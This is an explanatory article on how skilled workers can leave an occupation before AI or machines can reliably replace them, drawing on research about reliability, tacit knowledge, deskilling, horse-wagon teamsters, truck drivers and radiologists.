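# Losing skilled workers before AI can reliably replace them

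## Why expertise can run out before automation is ready

When people expect machines to take over an occupation, some act on this before the machines can do the work. Experienced staff find other jobs or retire, employers let people go or stop hiring, and school leavers train for something else. If the machines arrive late or work only some of the time, the organisation lacks people who could do the job by hand, and may lack anyone who can tell whether the machine has done it properly. Psychologists and economists have studied parts of this problem for decades, psychologists in chemical plants and aircraft, and economists in apprenticeship and in firms' reluctance to pay for training workers whom competitors can hire away.

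The risk arises during partial automation, when machines do part of a job and people must still do, check or repair the rest. At a supermarket self-checkout, for example, the till adds up the prices and takes the money, while an attendant clears errors and checks the age of anyone buying wine.

An organisation may need both an AI system and people who know the work for a long time, perhaps permanently. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason based on cost. An AI system reaches good accuracy fairly cheaply, but going from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more. A firm trying to minimise costs therefore stops improving the system once the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the wages it would save, and keeps people to do the remaining work. The paper estimates the effect for computer vision (software that interprets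 images), using 420 tasks in 263 occupations. For firms acting alone, about 11% of the work, measured by the wages paid for it, was worth automating, and most of the saving came from partial automation. That share rises sharply when many firms use the same system, and it covers only one kind of AI, so it is a poor guide to how much work language models will take over. The way costs rise with accuracy matters more, because it affects how long firms will still need skilled workers.

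Capability is how good a system's output is when it works, and reliability is how often it works as intended. A car that can do 200 kilometres an hour but starts on only four mornings out of five is capable but unreliable. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a firm whose workers take over when its AI system fails. In the model, reliability determines how often the firm has to fall back on a person, and greater capability alone does not make this less frequent.

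Capability and reliability can improve at different speeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The paper counted a system as reliable if it gave consistent results on repeated runs, tolerated small changes in its surroundings and had confidence that matched its success rate. Newer models still show a gap. *ShellBench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps, on 100 everyday tasks involving realistically untidy emails, receipts and spreadsheets (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of the tasks on average, but succeeded on all three attempts at only 48.8%. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the model would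 have succeeded on all three at about 24% of tasks. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks. It did roughly half the tasks dependably and succeeded about one time in four on the rest. A user who cannot tell beforehand which tasks it will do dependably has to check them all.

An employer who has watched an impressive demonstration has learned about capability. How many people the employer can spare depends on reliability.

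Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot fully put into words. A baker, for example, can feel when dough has been kneaded enough but could not capture that feeling in a recipe. Office work also relies on tacit knowledge. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) gives the example of an investment bank, where filling in a financial model is a standard procedure, but choosing the right model or noticing an odd figure that the standard checks miss takes judgement. Such knowledge spreads slowly because individuals hold it. Ide quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that it passes "only by example from master to apprentice". Ide also cites evidence from a Fortune 500 firm, where younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

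Tests of AI mostly leave this kind of knowledge out. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete, using self-contained tasks. Its results therefore compare the agents with a new hire or a freelancer, and give little indication of how they compare with someone who has known the project for years.

Training lag is the time between recruiting someone and when they can do skilled work unaided. For an apprentice electrician, it is typically about four years. An employer who suddenly wants more electricians can offer higher pay, but until new apprentices are ready, this mostly moves qualified electricians from one employer to another.

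### How expertise leaves

Early exit is the departure of skilled workers before the replacement for their work is reliable. Some quit, perhaps to move while their skills are still in demand. People who do enter a threatened trade may want extra pay, called an obsolescence rent, to compensate for its short life. Singh and colleagues add that a job in which the machine does most of the work builds little skill, so workers who can move also have reason to prefer an employer where they would learn more. Others retire early. Someone three years from a pension may see no point in learning a new system, and may also have more tacit knowledge than any of their colleagues. Employers let others go, often to get the savings expected from the new system before it has produced them.

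Non-entry means that fewer people enter an occupation, either because they avoid it or because employers stop hiring newcomers. It attracts less notice than redundancies because nobody loses a job. Researchers disagree about whether AI is already causing it. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists some studies that find falling employment or hiring among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and others that find no distinct drop.

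How a trade loses workers matters because different people control each route. An employer can choose not to lay off staff, and it can offer workers who are thinking of quitting retention pay, which they receive only if they stay until a stated date. It has much less influence over eighteen-year-olds who have read that the trade has no future. When experienced workers are certain to leave, the employer can still use knowledge capture, which means recording or passing on what they know before they go.

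Even when workers stay in their jobs, their skills can fade because they practise them less, which is called deskilling. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues found that experienced doctors working without AI detected adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures before AI assistance became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) explains why other researchers dispute the finding. The study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly. Research on older tools also gives some reason to worry less about deskilling, since classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' skills.

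Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also worry that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the basic skills. A headcount would not reveal this problem either. Practice may restore skills that have weakened from disuse, but a shortage of people needs a different remedy, because practice will not bring back specialists who have left for other work.

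### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it. Bainbridge, who had process plants and flight decks in mind, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they can't work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, because by then something unusual is happening. But operators build and keep that skill by controlling the process and seeing the results, and automation has taken away most of that practice.

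Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the people monitoring the automated plants of her day had earlier run them by hand. The systems were "riding on their skills", and nobody could expect later operators to have the same ones. She reported this as a concern and gave no data for it. Good results in a system's first ten years come from the machine together with people who learned the work without it, so the record becomes a weaker guide to future results once those people retire. Ordinary retirement is enough to cause this, and it happens sooner if workers leave early.

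People who used to do the work manually supply verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker. In the economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), as routine work shrinks, people lose the experience they need to verify AI output unless they maintain it through deliberate, realistic practice. Bainbridge had already concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. How much skill to keep in reserve depends on how much harm an undetected error would do.

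### When a loss of staff becomes a failure

Many occupations shrink without harm. Losing skilled workers causes harm only when three conditions hold at once: too few remain to do the work, the replacement is not yet reliable, and rebuilding the skilled workforce takes longer than the organisation can wait.

A hypothetical railway company has 100 signal technicians. In an ordinary year, 8 leave and 8 trainees qualify after four years of training. At the start of year 1, the company announces that by the end of year 3 a system will find and correct signal faults without human help. An early version already handles the easy faults, so the company now needs 75 technicians, though it would still need 100 without the system. The company stops taking trainees, and some current trainees quit. Technicians begin to leave at twice the usual rate. At the start of year 4, the system still fails too often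 to run alone. The company takes on enough trainees for 20 to qualify four years later, and does the same the following year.

| Year | Technicians at start | Leavers | Trainees who qualify | Technicians at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16 | 8 | 92 |
| 2 | 92 | 16 | 6 | 82 |
| 3 | 82 | 14 | 4 | 72 |
| 4 | 72 | 10 | 0 | 62 |
| 5 | 62 | 8 | 0 | 54 |
| 6 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 48 |
| 7 | 48 | 5 | 20 | 63 |
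| 8 | 63 | 5 | 20 | 78 |

By the end of year 1, the company has 92 technicians. It still looks overstaffed, but it already has too few to run the signals by hand if it has to switch the system off. It drops below 75 technicians at the end of year 3 and gets back above 75 at the end of year 8.

Small changes to this example would prevent the failure. If the system works dependably from year 4 and needs only 40 technicians to maintain it, 48 are more than enough. If a technician takes six months to train, the shortage is brief. If the line is a museum railway, it can close for a few years without stranding anyone.

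If instead nobody leaves early and the company only stops recruiting, the decision appears to do no harm for three years. Trainees already on the course continue to qualify, so there are still 100 technicians at the end of year 3, and the number falls below 75 only in year 7. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes this delay in firms that cut junior hiring, which save money immediately but later run short of people with internal knowledge and mature judgement.

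### From one employer's saving to an occupation's shortage

The railway company also had the option of hiring technicians from other railways. If one of ten such companies stops training and recruits 8 technicians a year from the other nine, it saves the whole cost of training and never runs short, while each of the others loses fewer than one technician a year on average. If all ten stop training, 80 technicians leave the trade each year without being replaced, and the companies soon have nobody left to recruit.

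*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) treats professional expertise as a commons, like a pasture that many herders share. An employer that cuts an entry-level post keeps all the gain, but every organisation that depends on the profession shares the loss of a future expert. Those organisations can recruit existing experts from one another, but recruiting cannot produce new ones on demand.

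Higher pay for scarce experts often does not solve this, because it does not make training profitable for firms. Singh and colleagues recount the explanation that the economist Gary Becker gave in 1962. Workers can take a widely useful skill to another employer, so their wages rise to match the skill and the firm that paid for the training recovers nothing. Trainees therefore have to bear the cost, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. Ide shows how automation can weaken this arrangement. Novices have little money and cannot borrow against skill they do not yet have, so they do routine work in exchange for access to experts. A machine that does routine work makes their labour worth less. In Ide's model, output rises when firms adopt the machine, but later growth can slow because some novices learn from weaker experts. This can happen even if the number of entry-level jobs stays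 the same.

All this is theory so far. Lovett predicts the depletion of a whole profession but acknowledges that nobody has yet observed it. The argument applies only where AI takes over the tasks beginners learn from and schools cannot easily provide the practice, so nursing and the building trades are less vulnerable. Some effects in the models also work against the loss of expertise. Ide finds that automation spreads expertise faster if it lets the best experts take on more juniors. Singh and colleagues find that when employers offer similar pay, they may compete for staff by offering work that builds skill, so the threat of workers leaving can lead a firm to train more. Lovett cites Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that preserved shared resources for long periods by agreeing who could use them and monitoring that use, but finds few comparable arrangements in the most vulnerable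 professions, particularly those without strong licensing.

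## Horse-wagon drivers before the motor truck

In 1910, more than 400,000 American men worked as teamsters, driving the horses that pulled freight wagons. Manufacturers already sold motor trucks, but nobody knew when trucks would be cheap and dependable enough to replace horses. The teamsters' history is therefore a test of whether people leave or avoid an occupation before the machines are ready. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) models how workers would behave in such a period and compares the predictions with US census records. The number of teamsters fell while their pay rose. Young men turned away from the work much more than older men did, and some older men took it up.

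### Why pay can rise in a threatened occupation

The model divides the decline of an occupation into three stages. In the no-threat stage, workers expect demand for their labour to stay as it is. In the threat stage, which Cavounidis and colleagues call "anticipatory dread", workers know that demand may collapse but not when, and the chance of a collapse is the same in every period. In the aftermath, the technology has arrived and demand is permanently lower. Employers' demand for labour does not change during the threat stage, so any change in pay or employment then comes from workers' expectations.

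Each worker in the model has two periods of working life, one young and one old. In the simplest version, a young worker chooses an occupation and keeps it for life. People differ in how much they dislike the job, so they need different wages to accept it. Someone enters if

*w* + *δ* × E(*w′*) ≥ (1 + *δ*) × *c*

where *w* is today's wage, E(*w′*) is the average wage the worker expects in the next period, and *c* is the wage the worker needs in each period. The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of one unit of money in the next period.

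Suppose that a worker needs 50 a period and that the discount factor is 0.9. Over two periods the worker needs 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 95. With no threat, a steady wage of 50 is just enough. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the wage drops to 25 in the second period, and that otherwise it stays the same. The lowest acceptable wage solves

*w* + 0.9 × (0.8*w* + 0.2 × 25) = 95

which gives 1.72*w* = 90.5, or a wage of about 52.6. The extra 2.6 is the obsolescence rent. If the chance of a drop is 50%, the equation becomes 1.45*w* = 83.75, and the worker needs about 57.8. The rent triples although the risk is only two and a half times as high, because the worker also has less chance of collecting the higher wage for a second period. The model assumes that workers care only about average earnings. People who dislike risk would want more.

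A wage of 52.6 would keep this worker willing to enter, but pay across the occupation would rise by less. If the wage stayed at 50 under the 20% threat, only people who need about 47.6 or less would still enter, and employers short of workers would raise pay. They would also want fewer workers at the higher wage, so pay would settle somewhere between 50 and 52.6, and the person who needs 50 would choose another job. The occupation would end up smaller and better paid. Falling demand for the work would instead lower both employment and pay, so researchers can look for signs of workers' fears in labour statistics.

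When the technology arrives, pay drops below the level where it later settles. The people who entered earlier cannot leave, so for a time too many workers compete for too few jobs.

In a second version of the model, some workers can change jobs when they are old, after seeing whether the technology has come. Under the 20% threat, a wage of about 51.7 is enough for the young worker in the example if they have a 50% chance of being able to leave, and 50 is enough if they can certainly leave. The rent compensates people for the risk of getting stuck, so occupations whose skills are useless elsewhere should have to pay the most.

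Older workers face a different choice because they have only one period left and know that the machines have not arrived in time to affect it. Those who need a wage of 50 will stay for 51.7, and those who need 51, who would have turned the job down before the threat, will now take it. In an interview broadcast by GBH (2024), Kevin Lang, one of the paper's four authors, said that an older worker in a badly paid job might see that truck drivers' wages look high and think, "maybe that's actually a good thing for me to get into." If enough people can change jobs in mid-career, the model predicts more older workers in the occupation than before the threat, even though the total number of workers has fallen.

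### Teamsters from 1900 to 1930

Thomas Edison declared in 1895 that motors would sooner or later drive the trucks in every large city, but progress was slow. According to calculations in a 1913 *Scientific American* article, horses could haul loads of half a ton or two tons further on a dollar than petrol trucks of the same size, though electric trucks did better than either. Manufacturers had not settled on petrol or electricity, and most roads were too poor for heavy vehicles. Trucks then proved useful in the First World War, and afterwards the army sold its surplus trucks to civilians. Cavounidis and colleagues date the threat stage from about 1910 to 1919 and the arrival of the technology to about 1919.

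The researchers have no record of what teamsters expected, so they infer it from the press. *Scientific American* published 96 articles on motor trucks between 1911 and 1920, up from about six in the previous decade. But newspapers remained cautious about replacing horses until World War I ended, so fear among teamsters may have been mild for much of the 1910s.

| Year | Teamsters, count by Cavounidis and colleagues | Teamsters, official census report | Share of employed men | Registered trucks |
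|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 407,747 | 361,308 | 1.75% | very few |
| 1910 | 421,983 | 443,735 | 1.38% | about 10,000 |
| 1920 | 350,657 | 419,450 | 1.07% | just over 1 million |
| 1930 | 177,815 | 111,178 | 0.47% | about 3.5 million (1929) |

The two counts differ because they are based on different definitions of the occupation. For example, Cavounidis and colleagues include men who made deliveries for shops, while the official report excludes them. The share of employed men in the table is based on the count by Cavounidis and colleagues.

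In both counts, the occupation collapsed in the 1920s, after trucks had spread. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of teamsters fell by 17% in one count and 5% in the other. Fear of trucks may not explain even that earlier decline. Teamsters' share of employed men fell by about a fifth in the 1910s, but it had fallen by about as much in the decade before, when there were hardly any trucks. By 1920 a million trucks were also on the road, and some had presumably already taken work from horses.

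The ages of the men who joined and left are better evidence. Cavounidis and colleagues used records that link individual men from one census to the next. For each age, they calculated what share of men in other jobs had become teamsters ten years later, and what share of teamsters were still teamsters, leaving out those who no longer worked at all. They compared both rates with those for 1900 to 1910.

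Men who were 20 in 1910 and worked in other jobs became teamsters over the next decade at only about 66% of the rate for men of the same age ten years before. Those who were already teamsters at 20 stayed at about 80% of the earlier rate. Both percentages rose with age, with some exceptions among the youngest men, and the oldest men were more likely to join, and more likely to stay, than men of their age had been ten years before. After 1920, once trucks were taking the work, both rates were below the earlier level at every age.

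The obsolescence rent explains why more older men would start driving horses for a living, since a man of 58 could collect the higher pay and retire before trucks replaced him. An occupation also grows older when fewer young people join it, and older workers often stay in a declining trade because their skills are worth little elsewhere, but neither fact explains why older men would enter one.

Cavounidis and colleagues repeated the exercise for general labourers to check whether older men in the 1910s were behaving differently whatever their trade. General labourers supplied the most recruits to the teamsters and, outside farming, took in the most men who left. Labourers' rates of entry and retention did not rise noticeably with age, apart from a modest slope in entry in the 1910s that was much weaker than the teamsters'. The comparison also makes the war a less likely explanation, because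 the army took young labourers too.

Young teamsters were also the most likely to switch to motor vehicles. Among teamsters who left for other work in the 1920s, 12.8% of those aged 26 to 35 became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 4.9% of those aged 56 to 65. The older men more often became labourers or farmers.

The wage evidence fits the model, but there is less of it. Cavounidis and colleagues used the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual records of union pay scales to compare teamsters in five large cities with workers in trades that had once paid similar wages, such as house painting and carpentry. Relative to those trades, teamsters' pay was 8.1% higher in 1919 than in 1913 to 1916, an increase of borderline statistical significance. It then fell 19.8% in a single year.

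The rise began only in 1917, the year the United States entered the war, and the Bureau collected no figures on teamsters' pay between 1901 and 1912. Cavounidis and colleagues accept that it would be "foolish" to attribute the whole increase to fear of obsolescence, since the war may have created more hauling work. But they see no sign of a freight boom, because the railways carried roughly the same tonnage each year from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919. Rail tonnage is an indirect measure of the work for wagons in city streets, so the war could still plausibly explain part of the increase.

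Even if fear drove young men away, there is no sign that it caused a failure like the one in the railway example, where too few technicians remained to run the signals. Most teamsters stayed through the 1910s, older recruits replaced some of the young men, and the trucks did arrive.

### Office workers, machine operators and truck drivers

Cavounidis and colleagues also looked for this pattern in 301 large US occupations from 2005 to 2019. They compared the occupations using 2013 ratings by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who had estimated how likely computers were to replace each of 702 occupations by about 2030. Cavounidis and colleagues estimated that an occupation rated certain to disappear had employment growth 3.5 percentage points a year lower than one rated completely safe. Its weekly earnings grew about 0.4 points a year faster, and its workers' average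 age rose by almost a year more over the 14 years.

Some of these occupations might already have been losing work to computers, so Cavounidis and colleagues repeated the test on occupations that had grown until 2013 and had not shrunk by more than 18% afterwards. The differences were smaller, but employment still grew about 2 points a year more slowly and earnings about 0.2 points faster. This combination suggests that people were avoiding the jobs, since a fall in demand would have pushed pay down.

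That inference depends on comparing similar workers. When Cavounidis and colleagues allowed for age, education and other personal characteristics, the effect on earnings over the whole period fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, although the effect after 2013 barely changed. The later effect could also have another explanation, because the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated most at risk tended to be badly paid, and low American wages were rising in the late 2010s for other reasons, including increases in state minimum wages. The test cannot show whether the workers had heard of the ratings or felt threatened.

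The evidence is less clear for today's truck drivers, whose possible replacement by self-driving trucks prompted the research. Cavounidis and colleagues compared men's moves into and out of truck driving in 2005–06 and 2015–18, using related jobs with a low risk of automation as a comparison group. Entry fell sharply among men aged 30 to 45 and rose among older men, except those close to retirement. Drivers aged 46 to 56 became more likely to stay. But entry among men aged 30 and under changed about as much as it did in the related jobs, even though the model predicts that they would be the most reluctant to enter.

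Employment and pay data are even harder to interpret. In an earlier version of *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2023) showed that the number of truck drivers fell relative to similar occupations in one government survey but rose in another. The relative fall was sharpest around the start of 2020, just before the pandemic. The 2024 version leaves these figures out because they might mislead readers about the strength of the evidence. It concludes that truck driving is probably in the threat stage but that it is too early to be sure, and notes that self-driving trucks have seemed "five years away" for a decade.

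Driverless trucks are closer now. One manufacturer aims to be building 1,000 trucks a year with Aurora's driverless technology by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). More than two million Americans drive heavy trucks, so even at that rate replacing them would take a long time. The date also depends on politics. California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters, the union that once organised the horse-wagon drivers, sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). Still, a Teamsters official told a Senate committee that hundreds of thousands of drivers would not lose their jobs "next week" (Land Line, *Driverless trucks may take the wheel, but what about the jobs?*, 2026).

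Drivers' pay is also rising, but for more immediate reasons than an obsolescence rent. *Driver pay continues to rise* (Guthrie, 2026) links the 2025 increase to a recovering freight market. Since then, the federal government has been removing immigrant drivers from the roads, 33,000 of them by December 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Trump administration has removed 33,000 truck drivers from roads*). In June 2026, trucking executives expected this enforcement to raise pay (FleetOwner, 2026, *Driver pay is rising on fleet executives' watch lists*). A shortage raises pay whether people avoid the job for fear of automation or lose their licences, so pay alone is not enough to tell what workers expect. The ages of drivers who join and leave the trade are more informative.

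Workers may also stay in an occupation even when they fear automation. *How Do Truckers Perceive and Respond to the Risks from Automation?* (Strain, Veuger and Shoag, 2024) surveyed truck drivers and found that those most concerned about automation were also the most likely to say they would invest further in driving. This was not true of the drivers who knew best how little community college costs. Drivers who overestimate the price of retraining may see no way out and try to become better drivers instead. The survey recorded intentions, and some drivers may since have acted differently, but it suggests that threatened workers can stay in their jobs because they are badly informed about the alternatives.

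### When older workers would leave as well

If older workers stay, a threatened occupation loses the people who would have become experts before it loses its current experts. The shortage then comes years later, as in the railway example when the company only stopped recruiting, and later still if higher pay persuades some experienced workers to delay leaving.

This result depends on the model's assumption that pay rises when workers become scarce. But many public bodies have fixed pay scales, and a private employer that expects to install a machine next year may leave posts empty rather than raise pay. Without higher pay, the threat of the new technology still discourages young people from entering the occupation, but older workers have no extra reason to stay. The model also leaves out employers who dismiss people in anticipation, because in the model demand for labour falls only when the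 technology arrives. Such employers can lose their most experienced staff first, particularly if those staff are also the most expensive.

Early pensions can reverse the prediction for older workers. In the example, an older worker who needs a wage of 50 stays for 51.7, but would leave if a pension made stopping work as attractive as a wage of 55. If a generous pension had always been available, people would have been leaving before the threat too, and the rise in pay would still keep a few of them. The danger is greater when the offer comes with the new technology, for instance when an employer pays staff to retire early so that it can shrink before the system is ready. Older workers may also leave if the change makes their last years at work unpleasant, perhaps because they must learn a system they will use only briefly.

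Training lag matters even more, because in the model a newcomer is as productive as anyone else from the first day. This is a reasonable simplification for teamsters but would be a poor one for signal technicians. Cavounidis and colleagues describe teamsters as low-skilled, and their older recruits were often labourers or farmers.

To add training to the example, suppose that newcomers spend the first quarter of a period learning, without pay, and that the 20% threat remains. An older recruit who needs 50 for the one period left must now earn about 66.7 once trained, because only three-quarters of the period is paid. A young recruit can spread the cost over two periods and needs about 61.6. Without training, the older recruit was cheaper to attract, at 50 against 52.6, but with training the young recruit is cheaper. Older people who already have the skill still need only 50 and have good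 reason to stay, but no one their age will join them. The occupation then depends on young recruits, and the threat is driving them away.

Dressmakers and milliners (makers of women's hats) show what this might look like in a skilled trade. They cut cloth to fit each customer, until factories and department stores replaced most of their work with ready-made clothing. In the 2023 version of their paper, Cavounidis and colleagues treated 1900 to 1910 as roughly the threat stage for these trades. In that decade, the share of employed 25-year-old women who worked in them fell from 8.59% to 5.01%. Among employed women over 55, it fell from 5.27% to 4.82%. The young again turned away much more than the old, but the share among older women fell slightly, while among the oldest teamsters it had risen. The total number of dressmakers and milliners still grew from about 409,000 to 435,000, before dropping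 to 235,000 by 1920.

The researchers had no consistent pay records for these women and could not track who joined and who left, so the difference from the teamsters may have some other cause. But it is what we would expect if few women in their fifties would learn to cut a dress for a few years of higher pay. An employer in such a trade cannot count on older recruits to fill the gap, so it will have skilled workers only as long as its present staff are willing to stay.

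## Radiologists after the forecast that AI would replace them

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from X-rays and other scans. They need five or six years of specialist training on top of a medical degree, so if young doctors avoid the specialty, nobody else can fill the gap. Freight companies recruited labourers in their fifties when young men stopped driving horses, but a hospital that runs short of radiologists cannot do the same.

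In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better than humans within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the two other AI researchers on stage did not object.

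Gans separates Hinton's prediction about how well AI would read images from his advice, which makes sense only if reading images is most of a radiologist's job and hospitals adopt the software quickly. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about the timing, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thought he was right about the direction, but now described AI as making radiologists faster and more accurate.

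### What medical students said

Several research teams have asked medical students whether AI puts them off radiology. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* surveyed 101 students in São Paulo in their fourth to sixth year. Just over half saw AI as a threat to the radiology job market, although 65 said they knew little about the technology. Of the 26 who had ever considered radiology, 18 had dropped the idea. Eleven of the 26 (42%) had dropped it because of AI, but in such a small group a few different answers would change that percentage a lot.

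A larger survey found a weaker effect. *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* asked 281 students whether AI would make them change their choice of specialty. Only 27 said yes, 95 perhaps and 159 no. Three-quarters of the students did not want to be radiologists, so most had no plans for a radiology career to give up. Students who did want to be radiologists were more hesitant.

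Students also answer these questions years before they apply. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 476 Saudi students in April 2019. Of these, 125 ranked radiology among their top three specialties, but only 34 ranked it first. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Preference of Radiology* surveyed 491 students at Jazan University, also in Saudi Arabia. Radiology was a top-three choice for 39% of second-year students but only 13% of interns, who are closest to choosing. The survey compared different people rather than following the same students, and the share did not fall steadily from year to year, but the gap suggests that many early preferences fade regardless of what happens with AI.

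### What applicants did

Applications are better evidence, because applicants are offering to commit years to the specialty. American medical graduates apply for residencies, which combine specialist training with paid work, and the national Match assigns them to posts each March. The table covers diagnostic radiology, the branch that mainly reads scans. The figures up to 2025 come from APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, and the number of posts in 2026 comes from the news site AuntMinnie (2026).

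| Year | Posts offered | Posts unfilled | Posts per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 10 | 55 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 18 | 61 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 35 | 64 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 17 | 60 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 1 | 53 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 0 | 50 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 4 | 52 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 20 | 57 |
| 2026 | 1,268 | 30 | about 61 |

Going by these figures, the number of applicants fell by about 10% between 2018 and 2020, which might be a delayed reaction to the forecast. It then rose by about 30% by 2023, when programmes filled every post. Strong students also kept applying. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2022) counted 197 members of the medical honour society Alpha Omega Alpha among the applicants in 2018 and 238 in 2022.

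Interest in radiology has fallen again since 2023. In APDR's preliminary figures for 2026, radiology had 15.5% fewer applicants than in 2023, while applicants to all specialties fell by only about 2%. Changes in immigration policy cannot be the main reason, because applicants from American medical schools fell by more than 18% from their peak and those from schools abroad by 12.5%.

Francis Deng, a radiologist and former board member of the organisation that runs the Match, thinks uncertainty about AI may be one cause, along with the economics of the specialty. He also points out, in RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026), that interest in radiology has always risen and fallen. Another possible cause is that 2023 was an unusually hard year to get in, which may have led some later students to judge their chances too poor. Deng estimates in Radiology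 Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) that 67% of applicants got a radiology post in 2023. But the rate had recovered to 81% by 2025, which should have drawn applicants back, and the number of applicants still fell slightly again in 2026. Fear of AI is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

British figures show no such decline. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every UK radiology department replied, hospitals have filled at least 99% of first-year training posts every year since 2013. Applicants per post rose from about 4 to 11. Doctors can apply to several specialties at once, so part of that rise may come from greater competition for training posts in all specialties.

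Qualified radiologists are also in demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025. A study by the American College of Radiology projected that the workforce would grow steadily until 2055, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025). The Royal College estimates that the UK needs another 2,313 full-time consultants (senior specialists), a shortfall of 32% that it expects to reach 40% by 2030.

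The college campaigns for more radiologists, and its forecasts have overestimated shortages before. Clinical Services Journal's *NHS needs thousands more radiologists to keep patients safe* reported an earlier prediction of a 44% shortfall by 2025, although the college has since changed its method. Hospitals also spent £362 million on outsourcing and temporary cover in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2021, which points to a real shortage.

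### Why fear of AI did not empty the training posts

Many more doctors apply to train in radiology than hospitals will take, so some can lose interest without leaving a post empty. If 42% of British applicants withdrew, the proportion in the São Paulo survey, more than six would remain for each post. The United States has fewer applicants per post, and the same loss there would leave about 95 for every 100 posts. The number of applicants is therefore a better early warning that doctors are avoiding radiology than the number of filled posts.

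High pay makes the risk of a short career easier to accept. For people already in training, leaving would also have meant giving up years of work. Of the British radiology residents who completed or left training between 2021 and 2025, many of whom had started after Hinton's remark, 94% completed it.

Demand for scans has grown faster than the workforce. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of complex scans in the UK, such as CT and MRI, rose by 5.9% a year and the number of consultants by 3.9%, so each consultant ended up with about 10% more of these scans to read. An AI tool that saved a tenth of the work would only have offset that increase. The growth in demand also makes it impossible to tell from pay alone whether radiologists receive an obsolescence rent, as the teamsters may have.

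Somebody must also take responsibility for the diagnosis. A radiologist signs the report and may be sued over a missed tumour. A hospital that let software report on scans without a radiologist would have to accept that risk or persuade the manufacturer to accept it.

Radiologists also do more than read images. British consultants spend 48% of their time reporting on scans, including time spent teaching residents while they report. They spend another 16% in meetings where specialists from several fields discuss patients, and 10% advising the doctors who request scans. But these other duties would not protect every job if software took over all the reporting. By the college's standard, the UK would then need roughly 3,700 consultants, and it employs about 4,400.

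### What AI does in radiology departments

*Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes AI tools that now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, including some that draft a preliminary interpretation. In the British census, 75% of departments used AI in some form and 58% used it to help interpret images. Of those using it for interpretation, 13% said AI had reduced their workload, 15% said AI had increased it, and nearly three-quarters saw no change.

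One radiologist told the college that AI helped with some parts of stroke imaging but slowed reporting, because the radiologist had to check the output, often thought it was wrong and then had to explain this in the report. Even a tool that is usually correct saves little time if radiologists still have to read every scan. Departments were more positive about software that drafts reports. Of its users, 24% said it had reduced their workload, but only 11% of departments had it.

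The census surveyed heads of department about workload and did not measure how often the software was right. A tool could leave the workload unchanged and still find cancers that radiologists would have missed. The answers also cover the twelve months before the census began in September 2025. Some departments had only just installed their tools, and newer systems may do better.

Wu argues that radiologists cannot safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Trainees still have to acquire this verification capacity even if software does most of the routine reading. The reported fall in unaided detection among colonoscopists raises a similar worry, that doctors who already have the skill could lose it.

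### If training had stopped in 2016

A radiology resident who wrote in The New Republic in 2024 was in the third year of college when Hinton made his forecast, and eight years later was only in the second year of residency. A decision to stop training radiologists would have taken nearly as long to have its full effect.

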